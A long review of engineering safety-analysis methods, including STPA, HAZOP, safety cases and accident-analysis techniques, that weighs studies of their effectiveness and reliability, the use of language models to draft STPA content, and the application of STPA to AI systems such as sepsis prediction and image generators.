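They tried the checklist on an example from ARP 4761, an industry guide to assessing the safety of civil aircraft. The guide analyses a fictitious airliner, and one function it covers is slowing the aircraft on the ground. It lists five ways this can go wrong, including a loss of all braking and uneven braking. It also lists conditions to allow for, such as a wet or icy runway, a crosswind and a loss of hydraulic power.

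Leong and colleagues drew hexagons for the aircrew, the ground crew, the aircraft's technical systems, the runway and the environment. With the checklist, they found three causal paths that they thought the guide's example did not make obvious:

| Causal path | What might happen | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot distraction | Bad practices distract the pilot while the aircraft is slowing down | Add it to the hazard analysis |
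| Hydroplaning | The wheels slide over water, and the automatic brakes' sensor does not detect the landing | Add it to the hazard analysis |
| Ground crew training | Controllers and emergency teams may not be ready for an emergency in bad weather | Track it until more is known |

The third path shows what the tracking rule is for. A team designing an aircraft has little reason to think about ground crews and probably can't find out how well they are trained. If it later learns that the crews follow an international runway safety programme, it can drop the question. But tests might show that the ground crews and pilots use different emergency procedures, a mismatch the team could then correct.

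Hydroplaning is a less impressive find. The guide had already listed wet runways, so the checklist added only the link from the water to the sensor. The STPA of an airliner's brakes in Leveson and Thomas's handbook includes the same scenario. Pilots and brake engineers also knew about hydroplaning long before 2017, and most of them would know without a checklist that pilots get distracted.

### Priorities and plans

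A team that keeps every doubtful cause will soon have too many to investigate. In his doctoral thesis, *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment*, Leong (2018) therefore added two stages after the checklist, which by then had more than 300 entries. In the second stage, the team gives each uncertainty two scores between 0 and 1. "Criticality" reflects how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be. "Expected effort" is the average of three scores for how complex the matter is, how new it is to the team, and how short the team is of people and time to study it. In the third stage, the team plans how to find out more and decides what would make it act.

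His main example is the Yongwen railway accident. On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in China, killing 40 people and injuring 172. The control centre's equipment had not registered the first train on that stretch of track, so it let the second proceed.

Leong started from an STPA of the accident that other researchers had published. He went through the checklist twice, first with the control structure and then with the unsafe control actions and their causes. He tried to ignore what he knew about the accident, and picked out four uncertainties:

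| What is uncertain | Criticality | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the workers who maintain the control equipment are too tired | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Whether the Shanghai Railway Bureau supports the equipment well enough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whether the software can cope with a wrong signal | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Whether staff can step in when a signal is wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 |

For the software, for example,

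expected effort = (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.7) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.7

Leong suggests first investigating the workers' fatigue, which is critical and easy to look into. The software and the staff's ability to step in would be next, with more people assigned to them, followed by the railway bureau's support.

The scores only illustrate the method, since Leong notes that the answers behind them are fictional. Scoring criticality is also difficult, because the team has to judge how likely a suspected cause is to do harm and may not know. Shell's analysts, for example, would have given ethylbenzene a low score. Leveson left likelihood out of STPA partly to stop teams from dismissing scenarios as unlikely, but Leong's second stage puts it back in. His method still keeps low-scoring items on the list, where someone may reconsider them.

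Expected effort has a similar drawback. Complexity and novelty partly reflect how little the team understands something, so a preference for easy questions would postpone the least understood ones. Leong sees this danger and advises teams to set aside more resources for questions that are both critical and hard.

The third stage improves on the 2017 tracking rule because a list of open questions is easy to ignore if nobody is responsible for answering them. In Leong's plan for the railway software, software engineers would start by reading the manuals and would report to a monthly safety meeting. If they found code that affected safety, they would go straight to the safety committee. If they learned nothing in two months, the committee would have to consider another plan.

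An answer can also raise a new question. Leong imagines a flight trial confirming that an aircraft can fly a certain profile. Someone then mentions that the pilot was very experienced, and nobody knows whether a junior pilot could do the same. A team that marked the first question as answered and moved on might never ask the second.

### What the evidence shows

Leong says the question about the railway software might have led analysts to the signalling error behind the collision. However, the STPA he started from already listed equipment whose design could not keep its data correct after a lightning strike and a component failure, so the checklist added little on this point. Anyone choosing four uncertainties from more than 300 prompts would also find it hard to ignore a known accident.

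In the thesis, Leong also added the method to a fault tree and an FMEA of an aircraft's wheel brakes, and found four more uncertainties. One was whether a heavy workload might affect the people handling an emergency. These examples show that analysts can fit the checklist into existing methods fairly easily. But Leong and his colleagues chose the cases and applied their own method, and no second team worked on the same cases without the checklist for comparison.

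To get outside opinions, Leong interviewed seven safety practitioners, each with at least five years' experience. Three were from Singapore's air force and four from a defence agency that supports it. He showed them the Yongwen example and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Most respondents said that they often lacked information they needed for a safety assessment. On average, they rated the statement that assessments manage such uncertainty well at 2.4. Most respondents strongly agreed that the checklist could help them notice things they would otherwise miss, but they were divided on whether using it was worth the effort, and the average rating was 3. The more experienced respondents were more doubtful that it was worth the effort. Leong suggests that they may have seen many earlier initiatives fail.

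In their comments, several worried that nobody would have time to go through the whole list or know when to stop. Some doubted that one could score the criticality of something so uncertain. Some said they had no need to set priorities because their organisations expected them to deal with every safety concern at once. Leong replies that this expectation may lead people to drop doubtful causes, because once they write a concern down they have to resolve it. If he is right, a list on which questions may stay open would help.

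The interviews are weak evidence that the method works, because the participants were judging an example and none had used the method on a project of their own. Leong's research also had the air force's support, which may have led some of them to judge it more favorably. He acknowledges that people may agree with statements to please the interviewer, and that seven participants are too few for statistical analysis.

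The air force then began to adapt the method. For one engineering test, its experts cut the checklist to 17 topics, each with questions such as whether the testing schedule was realistic. The cut made the checklist usable but removed fatigue and distraction, two of the human causes in the York team's own examples. Leong recognised that a shorter list would prompt fewer ideas, and planned to review it after three months so that people would not become fixed on the chosen topics. He also planned to follow the method on one project for at least six months.

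There seems to be no published report of how that went, or of anyone else adopting the method. No trial appears to have tested whether teams that use it miss fewer hazards. The case for it therefore depends mainly on reasoning, which is good for the tracking list because the list takes little effort and would preserve suspicions like the one at Nanhai. The reasoning is less convincing for the checklist, because every prompt takes time and nobody has measured how many useful ideas the prompts produce.

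### Forgotten causes and unknown ones

Leong and colleagues say that their checklist turns unknown uncertainties into known ones. They took every entry from published work, so somebody already knew about each kind of cause. A team can use the checklist to recall causes it forgot or to learn about causes that specialists in another field know. Seeing "distraction" on an official list might also have given the junior engineer at the flight-trial meeting the confidence to speak.

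A general prompt can lead to a specific cause that nobody knows about. The York checklist includes "supplier management", and an analyst at Moerdijk who saw those words beside "catalyst" might have asked whether the supplier had changed anything. But it is easy to pick out the right entry when one already knows what happened.

A checklist helps much less when people already have an answer that is wrong. "Cracking" is on the York list too, but before the Aloha accident the engineers responsible for early Boeing 737s could have ticked that entry in good faith, because they trusted their design to stop cracks.

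*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee of the engineering company Bosch, separates these problems more sharply. They use the example of an astronomer who predicts the paths of two planets by treating each as a single point. Her predictions will be slightly off, and she can improve them by learning how the mass is spread inside each planet. But this won't help if there is a third planet she doesn't know about. She will discover it only when the two planets move in a way her model can't explain. Gansch and Adee keep the term "epistemic" for the first kind of ignorance and call the second "ontological".

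They write about self-driving cars, which encounter situations that no designer has listed. They advise designers to prevent some of the uncertainty by keeping the system simple or restricting where it may operate. For the rest, they think monitoring the system in use works better than building in backups, because engineers can only design backups around what they already know. The drawback of monitoring is that the first sign of an unforeseen problem may be an accident.

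### Doubt in a safety case

A regulator or customer deciding whether a system is safe enough usually sees the finished analysis but not the discussions behind it. In defence, aerospace, railways and other industries, the developer often presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

Take a tank with a relief valve. The main claim is that the tank won't burst in normal use. One supporting claim is that the valve will open before the pressure becomes dangerous, and the evidence is a set of factory tests. Suppose the factory tested new valves, but the one on the tank is ten years old. The tests then don't quite support the claim, but a reader might not notice, because the author has no reason to point out the gap.

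In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and two colleagues proposed writing one argument for why the system is safe and a second, linked one, called a confidence argument, for why a reader should trust each step of the first. The confidence argument also lists the gaps that remain. For the tank, it would include the valve's age, and the writer would have to explain why the age doesn't matter or say what test would settle the question. An assessor could disagree with the explanation but would at least know about the problem.

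Leong and colleagues suggest using the causes on their tracking list in such confidence arguments. They also want developers to begin the safety case during design, rather than near the end, as often happens, when the system is harder to change. Gansch and Adee would go further and have the safety case show that the developers have dealt properly with possible causes that nobody has thought of. This is harder to document than a known cause such as an old valve, but a developer could at least describe how it will watch for surprises and who will respond to them.

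### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Leveson doubts that developers will look hard for gaps in their own safety cases. In a 2011 article, she argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one wants to show and overlook evidence against it. Engineers trying to show that a system is safe will collect different evidence from engineers trying to show that it is dangerous, even if both groups are honest.

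In her 2026 paper, Leveson adds that checking safety late makes this worse. Once a system is nearly finished, fixing a serious flaw may mean changing the system's requirements, which can ruin the project. People are then under pressure not to find one, and checking safety becomes a formality. Leong and colleagues make a similar complaint about late safety cases, but they would start the safety case earlier, while Leveson would put the effort into hazard analysis during design.

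Her example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire shortly after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but they had missed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

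The review supports Leveson's account of the bias, but it also describes a failure to follow up doubts that people had recorded. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards on its list "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and the ministry's project team still accepted the work. Questions on the York tracking list could also go unresolved if the people who keep it are eager to finish. Leong's third stage, which gives each question to a named person with a deadline, would have made the neglect harder to miss, though it wouldn't ensure that the person cared about the answer.

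A single crash can't show that safety cases generally do more harm than good. The faults in the Nimrod's design were much older than its safety case, which failed to reveal them. To know whether safety cases make people miss hazards, one would have to compare similar systems with and without them.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He also proposed the name "risk case" so that authors would think about danger from the beginning. Other defenders of safety cases have tried to build the search for problems into the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a method in which the author lists reasons to doubt each claim, then tries to eliminate them with evidence. For the relief valve, the doubts might be that it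 has corroded, that someone has shut it off, or that the tests were unrealistic. If the author can rule out only two, the author reports that two out of three doubts have been eliminated, and the reader can see which one is left.

This partly answers Leveson, because an author who follows the method has to look for ways to be wrong. But the author still chooses which doubts to list. Someone who wants a good score can list 20 doubts that are easy to dismiss and leave out the one that matters, so an assessor should read the doubts and not just count them. An STPA could supply better doubts, because its causal scenarios already describe how the system could become dangerous. A developer could require the safety case to answer each scenario.

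## Do these methods find more hazards, and do analysts agree?

An STPA can benefit a safety case only if it reveals causes that the developer would otherwise have missed. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds more causes than the older methods and takes less time.

A fair test of this claim would give equally skilled teams the same system, information and amount of time, with each team using a different method. Nobody on the teams would know what later went wrong. The hardest part would be setting a standard for what the teams should have found. Later accidents reveal only some of the dangers, and a list from experts may also miss some. A list that combines all the teams' findings would leave out any cause that every team missed, so missing it would not lower any team's score.

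The researchers should also count false alarms, which are listed causes that could not lead to a loss. Suppose a plant has 20 real causes of a fire. One team lists 25 causes, 15 of them real, and another lists 200, 18 of them real. The second team misses two causes instead of five, but engineers have to check 182 false alarms instead of 10. The longer list may be worthwhile if each check takes little work and a fire would kill people.

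### A fertiliser plant

Leveson considers the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP to be a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas. The study covered the plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which had both automatic and human controls. Before the system went into service, an experienced team did a HAZOP that produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, procedures and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations).

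A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the design did not require a valve supplying seal gas to close when the methanator (a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane) shut down automatically. The HAZOP team had not noticed that this requirement was missing.

An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before it went into service. By Leveson's account, the team knew nothing about the fire, but its results included the causes and corrections that people at the plant had identified afterwards. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. Its members knew the plant less well, although they could ask questions that arose from their analysis. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. The STPA team did better at finding unsafe or missing logic in the automatic controls, and operators'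 mistaken assumptions about what those controls would do.

The study avoids two weaknesses that Leveson complains about in many published comparisons, which use an inexperienced STPA team or a very simple system. MIT also describes it as a "blind study" in its list of publications.

But the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP team had already missed a cause of the fire, so the STPA team could not do worse on that cause. Some of the 436 actions may have prevented other accidents, which would not appear in the plant's records. A fairer comparison would also include plants where an accident followed an STPA, to see whether a HAZOP team could find what the STPA team had missed.

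Leveson does not report how many scenarios the STPA team listed or how many were false alarms. The study covers one plant and one fire, and Thomas, who co-wrote it, helped develop STPA. Only one team used each method, so the difference in results could also have come from the people on the teams.

### Twenty-one students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) dealt with some of these problems by randomly assigning 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. Each group analysed the same three systems: a train's door controls, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Each group also used every method once, so a strong group or an easy system could not favour one method throughout. The students did not know the experiment's hypotheses.

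For each method, a group had two hours of training and up to two hours of work. Its task was to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. The averages were:

| Measure | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the different types of requirement found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
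| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements found were statistically significant, and STPA took significantly longer than the other two methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore call it more effective but less efficient. However, dividing the requirements by the time puts STPA slightly ahead, at about 23 per cent of the total per hour, compared with 21 per cent for FMEA and 16 per cent for fault trees. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use.

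Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the real items that someone finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent:

44.3 + 32.6 + 23.1 = 100

This would happen if no two groups found the same requirement, or if the total counted a requirement once for each group that found it. The second explanation seems more likely. Either way, the measure compares only the lengths of the lists. We can't use it to determine how many important requirements each group missed, or whether the longer lists contained more mistakes.

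The types of requirement came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have helped STPA. Each method's result also depends on only three lists, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA leads beginners to write more software requirements, but not that it takes them less time. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA for systems with a lot of software, this time over functional hazard analysis, which examines the effects of each system function failing.

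### The aviation authorities

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project, funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which regulators tried STPA themselves. The participants were specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations' civil aviation organisation and NASA. More than 80 per cent had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

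The participants learned STPA in workshops and then applied it, alone and in groups, to real systems that had already undergone the standard assessments. They learned only afterwards about flaws and safety incidents discovered in service. According to the report, they had found real flaws in design, requirements and operations that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. They recommended making STPA part of modern safety assessments.

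Specialists who had only recently learned STPA could use it to find real flaws, which counts in its favour. But the project has the same weakness as the fertiliser study, because it tested STPA against flaws that had survived the standard assessments. The report's key findings do not include how many of these flaws the participants found or missed, or how many false alarms they raised.

Most of the key findings are the participants' opinions. For example, most participants believed that STPA would reveal the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes were well known in aviation by the time of the project, so this opinion may reflect hindsight bias. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors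 at the FAA, so neither was neutral. The report carries a notice that its conclusions are not FAA policy.

The participants also pointed out that a company has little reason to tell its regulator about a new danger it finds with a new method, because doing so may delay certification and attract extra scrutiny. A company could therefore use a better method to find risks that its regulator does not learn about.

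### Would another analyst reach the same result?

Different teams using the same method often get different results, so comparing methods with one team each can mislead. In a 2022 study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three teams used AcciMap to analyse the same healthcare incident and drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. If researchers had compared only the first and third teams, and the third had used a new method, they might have credited that method with finding twice as many links. The teams agreed more about people's actions and physical processes than about the organisation, which is what sociotechnical methods are supposed to explain.

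Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, measured agreement among 30 people, most of whom had jobs related to safety or human factors. After training, which included a practice analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, the participants analysed a 2018 accident in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They spent an hour using each of three methods: AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of tasks. They repeated the analyses four weeks later.

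The researchers gave the participants the contributing factors in advance, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST. With AcciMap, the participants had to put each factor at the right level and draw arrows between factors. With CAST, they received a finished control structure, matched each factor to a control or feedback link in it, and classified what had gone wrong there. The main measure was the hit rate, the share of the choices in one analysis that also appeared in another:

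| Task | Same person, four weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: put factors at levels | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap: draw arrows | 36% | 27% |
| CAST: match factors to links | 66% | 61% |
| CAST: classify the flaws | 43% | 56% |

Hulme and colleagues wanted at least 80 per cent agreement, and none of the tasks reached it. Agreement was lowest for the arrows in AcciMap. A second person typically drew only about a quarter of the arrows that the first had drawn, and people failed to reproduce most of their own after a month. The arrows represent the causal links, so they are the part of the chart that matters most for deciding what caused what.

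In the last row, different people appear to agree with each other more than individuals agreed with their own earlier judgments, probably because the two columns describe different groups. The first column includes all 30 participants, while the second compares ten of the more experienced ones after a second round of training.

A simple percentage of agreement would have hidden the problem. With 37 factors, there are

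37 × 36 = 1,332

possible arrows. Suppose that two analysts draw 40 arrows each and have 10 in common. They agree about those 10 and about the 1,262 that neither of them drew, which is 95 per cent of all the possible arrows. Yet they share only a quarter of the arrows that either one drew. For the same reason, the low false alarm rates in the study are not very reassuring.

Hulme and colleagues also combined the hits, misses, false alarms and correct omissions into a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation between different people was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. CAST's was significantly higher, but its users had fewer factors to sort and a ready-made diagram to sort them into. The researchers say that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures. Participants would also have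 had more to disagree about if they had needed to find the factors themselves.

In an earlier comparison, from 2019, Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson examined four independent analyses of the 2014 sinking of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry. Here the analysts identified the causal factors themselves. The factors overlapped by 65 per cent between analyses based on STAMP and by 38 per cent between AcciMap analyses, but by as little as 8 per cent between the two methods. This fits the idea that investigators find what their method directs them to look for, although some of the gap may come from analysts describing the same factor in different words.

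In a test of STPA and two other methods for predicting risks, analysts identified the most risks with STPA. For all three methods, however, analysts' first and second attempts matched only weakly to moderately, as did their results and an outside standard. The methods did not differ significantly on either measure, so the longer list did not make STPA more accurate.

### Agreement and accuracy

Analysts can agree and still be wrong, as the staff at Moerdijk were about ethylbenzene. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing trained practitioners' analyses with experts' analyses of the same accident. The match was again weak to moderate for AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet. They concluded that these methods need more evidence before people can use them with confidence. The study could only measure agreement with experts,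 because nobody has a complete list of an accident's causes.

A recent review adds little to the comparison. In *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*, Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that had applied such methods to deaths and serious injuries, and kept five of the 782 records they found. One of the five applied AcciMap, FRAM and STAMP to a single accident, at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, and judged STAMP the most comprehensive.

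Another of the five sorted the causes of Brazilian machinery accidents with HFACS, a classification built on Reason's Swiss cheese model. The analysts identified unsafe acts by workers in about 90 per cent of the cases and organisational influences in 56 per cent. They may have identified organisational influences less often only because the accident reports contained less information about organisations.

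Porter and colleagues conclude that the existing methods are hard to use and concentrate too much on errors, and they propose an alternative called SCALE. Incident Analytics, the company behind SCALE's software, paid for the review and is listed among the authors' affiliations. Porter and colleagues report that people have used SCALE to analyse more than 10,000 incidents, but they report no test of whether its users agree with each other or identify the right causes.

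### Help from language models

An STPA can require analysts to write and check a lot of text. If a system has 20 control actions and each can be unsafe in four ways, there are up to 80 unsafe control actions. Four kinds of scenario for each would make 320 scenarios. Researchers have therefore tried giving some of the work to large language models.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the diagram of an airliner's wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the answers:

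| Judgement | Unsafe control actions | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

In earlier studies, about half the answers or fewer were correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues thought their results were better partly because GPT-4o had access to the whole diagram, unlike the models in some earlier studies.

However, the score for the scenarios is too high. The lists also contained hazards from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One described a communication error that stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is unrelated to an aircraft's brakes. The judges rated all 22 correct and useful. If those are counted as failures, the success rate is 27 out of 50, or 54 per cent. Some of the other scenarios were also weak. In one, the aircraft would lose its structural integrity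 because of a structural failure of the wing, which only restates the hazard.

A second experiment had a clearer standard. The researchers took 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook and asked the model whether the hazard in each pair could lead to the loss. The model proposed every link in the handbook, plus some others. In a radiation therapy example, half of the model's links were not in the handbook, but some of these "false alarms" were reasonable. The handbook had not linked unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with the injury of a patient or non-patient, although such exposure can obviously injure a non-patient.

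The handbook is public, so GPT-4o may have learned its examples during training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also did not measure how much time the model saved or which causes it missed. Far more capable models have since appeared, so the error rates are probably out of date. But a test of a newer model would still need stricter judges and a system whose analysis was not in its training data.

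### Pooling the results

If individual analysts miss different hazards, an organisation can combine their lists. Dallat and Salmon examined this with Net-HARMS, another method for predicting risks, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were much more accurate. Experts who reviewed the participants' false alarms thought some might be credible risks. As with the radiation example, an apparent false alarm may reveal a gap in the standard.

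Suppose that each analyst finds 40 per cent of the real causes, and that what one finds does not depend on what the others find. Then the share that at least one of three analysts finds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78

or 78 per cent. But if each analyst also raises 30 different false alarms, the combined list has 90 of them. Hulme and colleagues warn that pooling unreliable analyses adds noise for this reason. Engineers would have to examine the extra causes, and they could not safely discard one just because only one analyst had listed it.

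The calculation is also too optimistic, because analysts at the same plant tend to share mistaken beliefs, as they did at Moerdijk. Adding outsiders would help more than adding analysts from the same plant. A language model might also help, since the plant's habits would not have shaped it, although it could repeat mistakes common in published documents.

The *Sewol* analyses overlapped much less between methods than within them, which suggests using different methods as well as different people. A second method may add more new causes than a second team using the same one. At the fertiliser plant, the HAZOP team contributed detailed knowledge of the process and the STPA team found a missing requirement in the controls, so the safest choice for a new plant may be to use both methods.

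## What happens when the methods are applied to AI systems?

Engineers developed this field's methods for chemical plants, aircraft and other systems whose designers decide how each part should behave. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply some of them, mainly Leveson's STAMP and STPA, to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the systems they studied use machine learning, in which a program called a model gets its behaviour from examples or trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

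One attraction was that STPA can deal with harm that occurs when every component works. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of a model that helped to decide which American patients would get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients in the US spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Suppose that two women are equally ill, but one's care cost $10,000 last year and the other's cost $6,000 because she had trouble getting to a doctor. A model that predicted both costs exactly would still rank the second woman as healthier, and a test of its accuracy would find nothing wrong. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for such tests.)

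AI systems also have little failure history, but STPA doesn't need one. A developer may replace a model within months, so the failure records soon describe an older model, and there are no records of a loss that has never happened.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wrote an early paper on the subject in 2022. Kroll and colleagues cite it among the works that recommend STAMP for AI. Dobbe later helped adapt STPA itself.

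### Three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE:

| System | What the model does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning in a Dutch hospital | Predicts sepsis, a dangerous illness, in premature babies | A doctor |
| Insulin dosing, under development in Canada | Learns to adjust the dose for each diabetic patient | The model |
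| Image generators | Turn written descriptions into pictures for video storyboards | An artist |

Rismani and colleagues found that all four steps of STPA carried over, though some needed more changes than others. Developers said they could choose a model's data and design but could see little of what the model learned. The researchers therefore drew the system's boundaries around stages of development and use, not around the model.

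This helped them find hazards in the data. In the Dutch case, one hazard was a training dataset with information that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For instance, doctors might order a certain blood test mainly when they are worried. A model could then do well on past cases by learning that tested babies are often ill. In use, it would raise the alarm only after a doctor was worried enough to order the test, which is too late for an early warning.

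The control structure was harder to draw than an aircraft brake's because an AI model's position in the structure can change. The sepsis model normally advises the doctor. If the hospital required doctors to act on every alert, the model would in effect control the doctor. Analysts using PHASE are meant to consider how control shifts with context.

The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. Some were familiar, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others came from the organisation, such as giving image-model developers incomplete safety requirements or no time to meet them before a launch. For the last step, Rismani and colleagues added a type of causal scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model can do and the safeguards no longer fit.

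These cases show that an analyst can apply STPA to AI, but not that it finds more than other methods would. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The analysis of the sepsis model's clinical use concerned a simulation, because the hospital was still running the model in the background.

### When people disagree about the loss

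Engineers usually start an STPA from losses that nobody disputes, such as a plane crash. Rismani and colleagues found that this first step needed substantial reinterpretation for AI. The losses they identified for the image generators included loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility, which people disagree about.

A stricter filter for harmful prompts and pictures stops more harmful pictures but also more harmless ones, which an artist may count as a loss of creativity. For the lock on an aircraft's thrust reversers, engineers mainly needed to know how often each kind of error would happen, but people could know both of the filter's error rates exactly and still disagree about how strict it should be.

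Even people who name the same loss may mean different things by it. The PHASE guideline uses the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and lists "loss of justice" among the losses. Suppose that a similar program rates two groups of 100 defendants (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
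| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80 per cent of those rated high risk reoffend, so the rating means the same thing for everyone. But among people who don't reoffend, the program wrongly rates 10 out of 50 (20 per cent) as high risk in group A and only 4 out of 80 (5 per cent) in group B. People may disagree about whether this gap is a serious injustice or no injustice at all. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program can't remove the gap without changing what "high risk" means in one group or identifying a different share of each group's reoffenders.

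Under PHASE, analysts should list no more than ten losses, drawn from stakeholders' values, published lists of harms and existing regulations, so someone has to decide whose losses to leave out. Rismani and colleagues accept that the method can't force an analyst to be thorough, but say that a written list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. Readers of their own list for COMPAS, for example, can see that it includes the developer's reputation and the judge's credibility but not injury to someone attacked by a wrongly released defendant.

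The example also classifies a judge's misunderstanding of a prediction as a hazard. In STPA, this misunderstanding is a wrong process model, a cause that belongs in the last step of the analysis.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues are more cautious about whether STAMP suits AI. Most of their paper is about organisations, and they draw six lessons from earlier disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned:

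| Lesson | Earlier case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat good benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies see themselves in a race |
| Bad news doesn't travel | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
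| Safe components don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Designers push responsibility onto users | Uber's self-driving car | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

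Perrow's objection to studying only failures applies to this list. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the technology industry, but if most companies rush and dislike bad news, we can't use those habits to predict which company will have an accident. The habits may still be worth changing because they make it harder to act on a warning.

Their most practical example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, which the engineers call an error budget. A target of 99.9 per cent over 30 days allows

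30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

of downtime. Once the site has used that up, the engineers can delay new features, and a manager who overrules them has to account for it. The rule settles the argument before anyone is under pressure to launch. But it depends on a failure that is easy to count and that the company itself wants to avoid. An unfair decision about a patient is often neither.

Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson, whose view they summarise as "probability is unknowable". That claim is too strong for AI, as it is for other software. A company can sample a chatbot's conversations and count the harmful answers. But the count is much less useful for a new model or a new use, and it doesn't show the likelihood of a kind of loss that nobody has seen yet.

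They leave open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere. They ask whether its tools need to change for systems that learn from examples, and whether translating social harms into engineering terms would narrow people's understanding of them. They also warn that an analysis is valid only within the boundary its authors draw, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people may treat passing it as proof of safety. This happened with the Nimrod's safety case, and it could happen with Rismani and colleagues' sepsis analysis if a hospital's managers forgot that it dealt with simulated use.

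### Doubts that are sharper for AI

Other researchers have used STPA to study how people might lose control of AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists earlier applications, including Mylius's 2025 study of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Leveson designed STPA partly for systems that don't exist yet, so using it early isn't a misuse, although Kroll and colleagues object to research on hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. The problem with using it early is that an analyst can know only so much about the causes.

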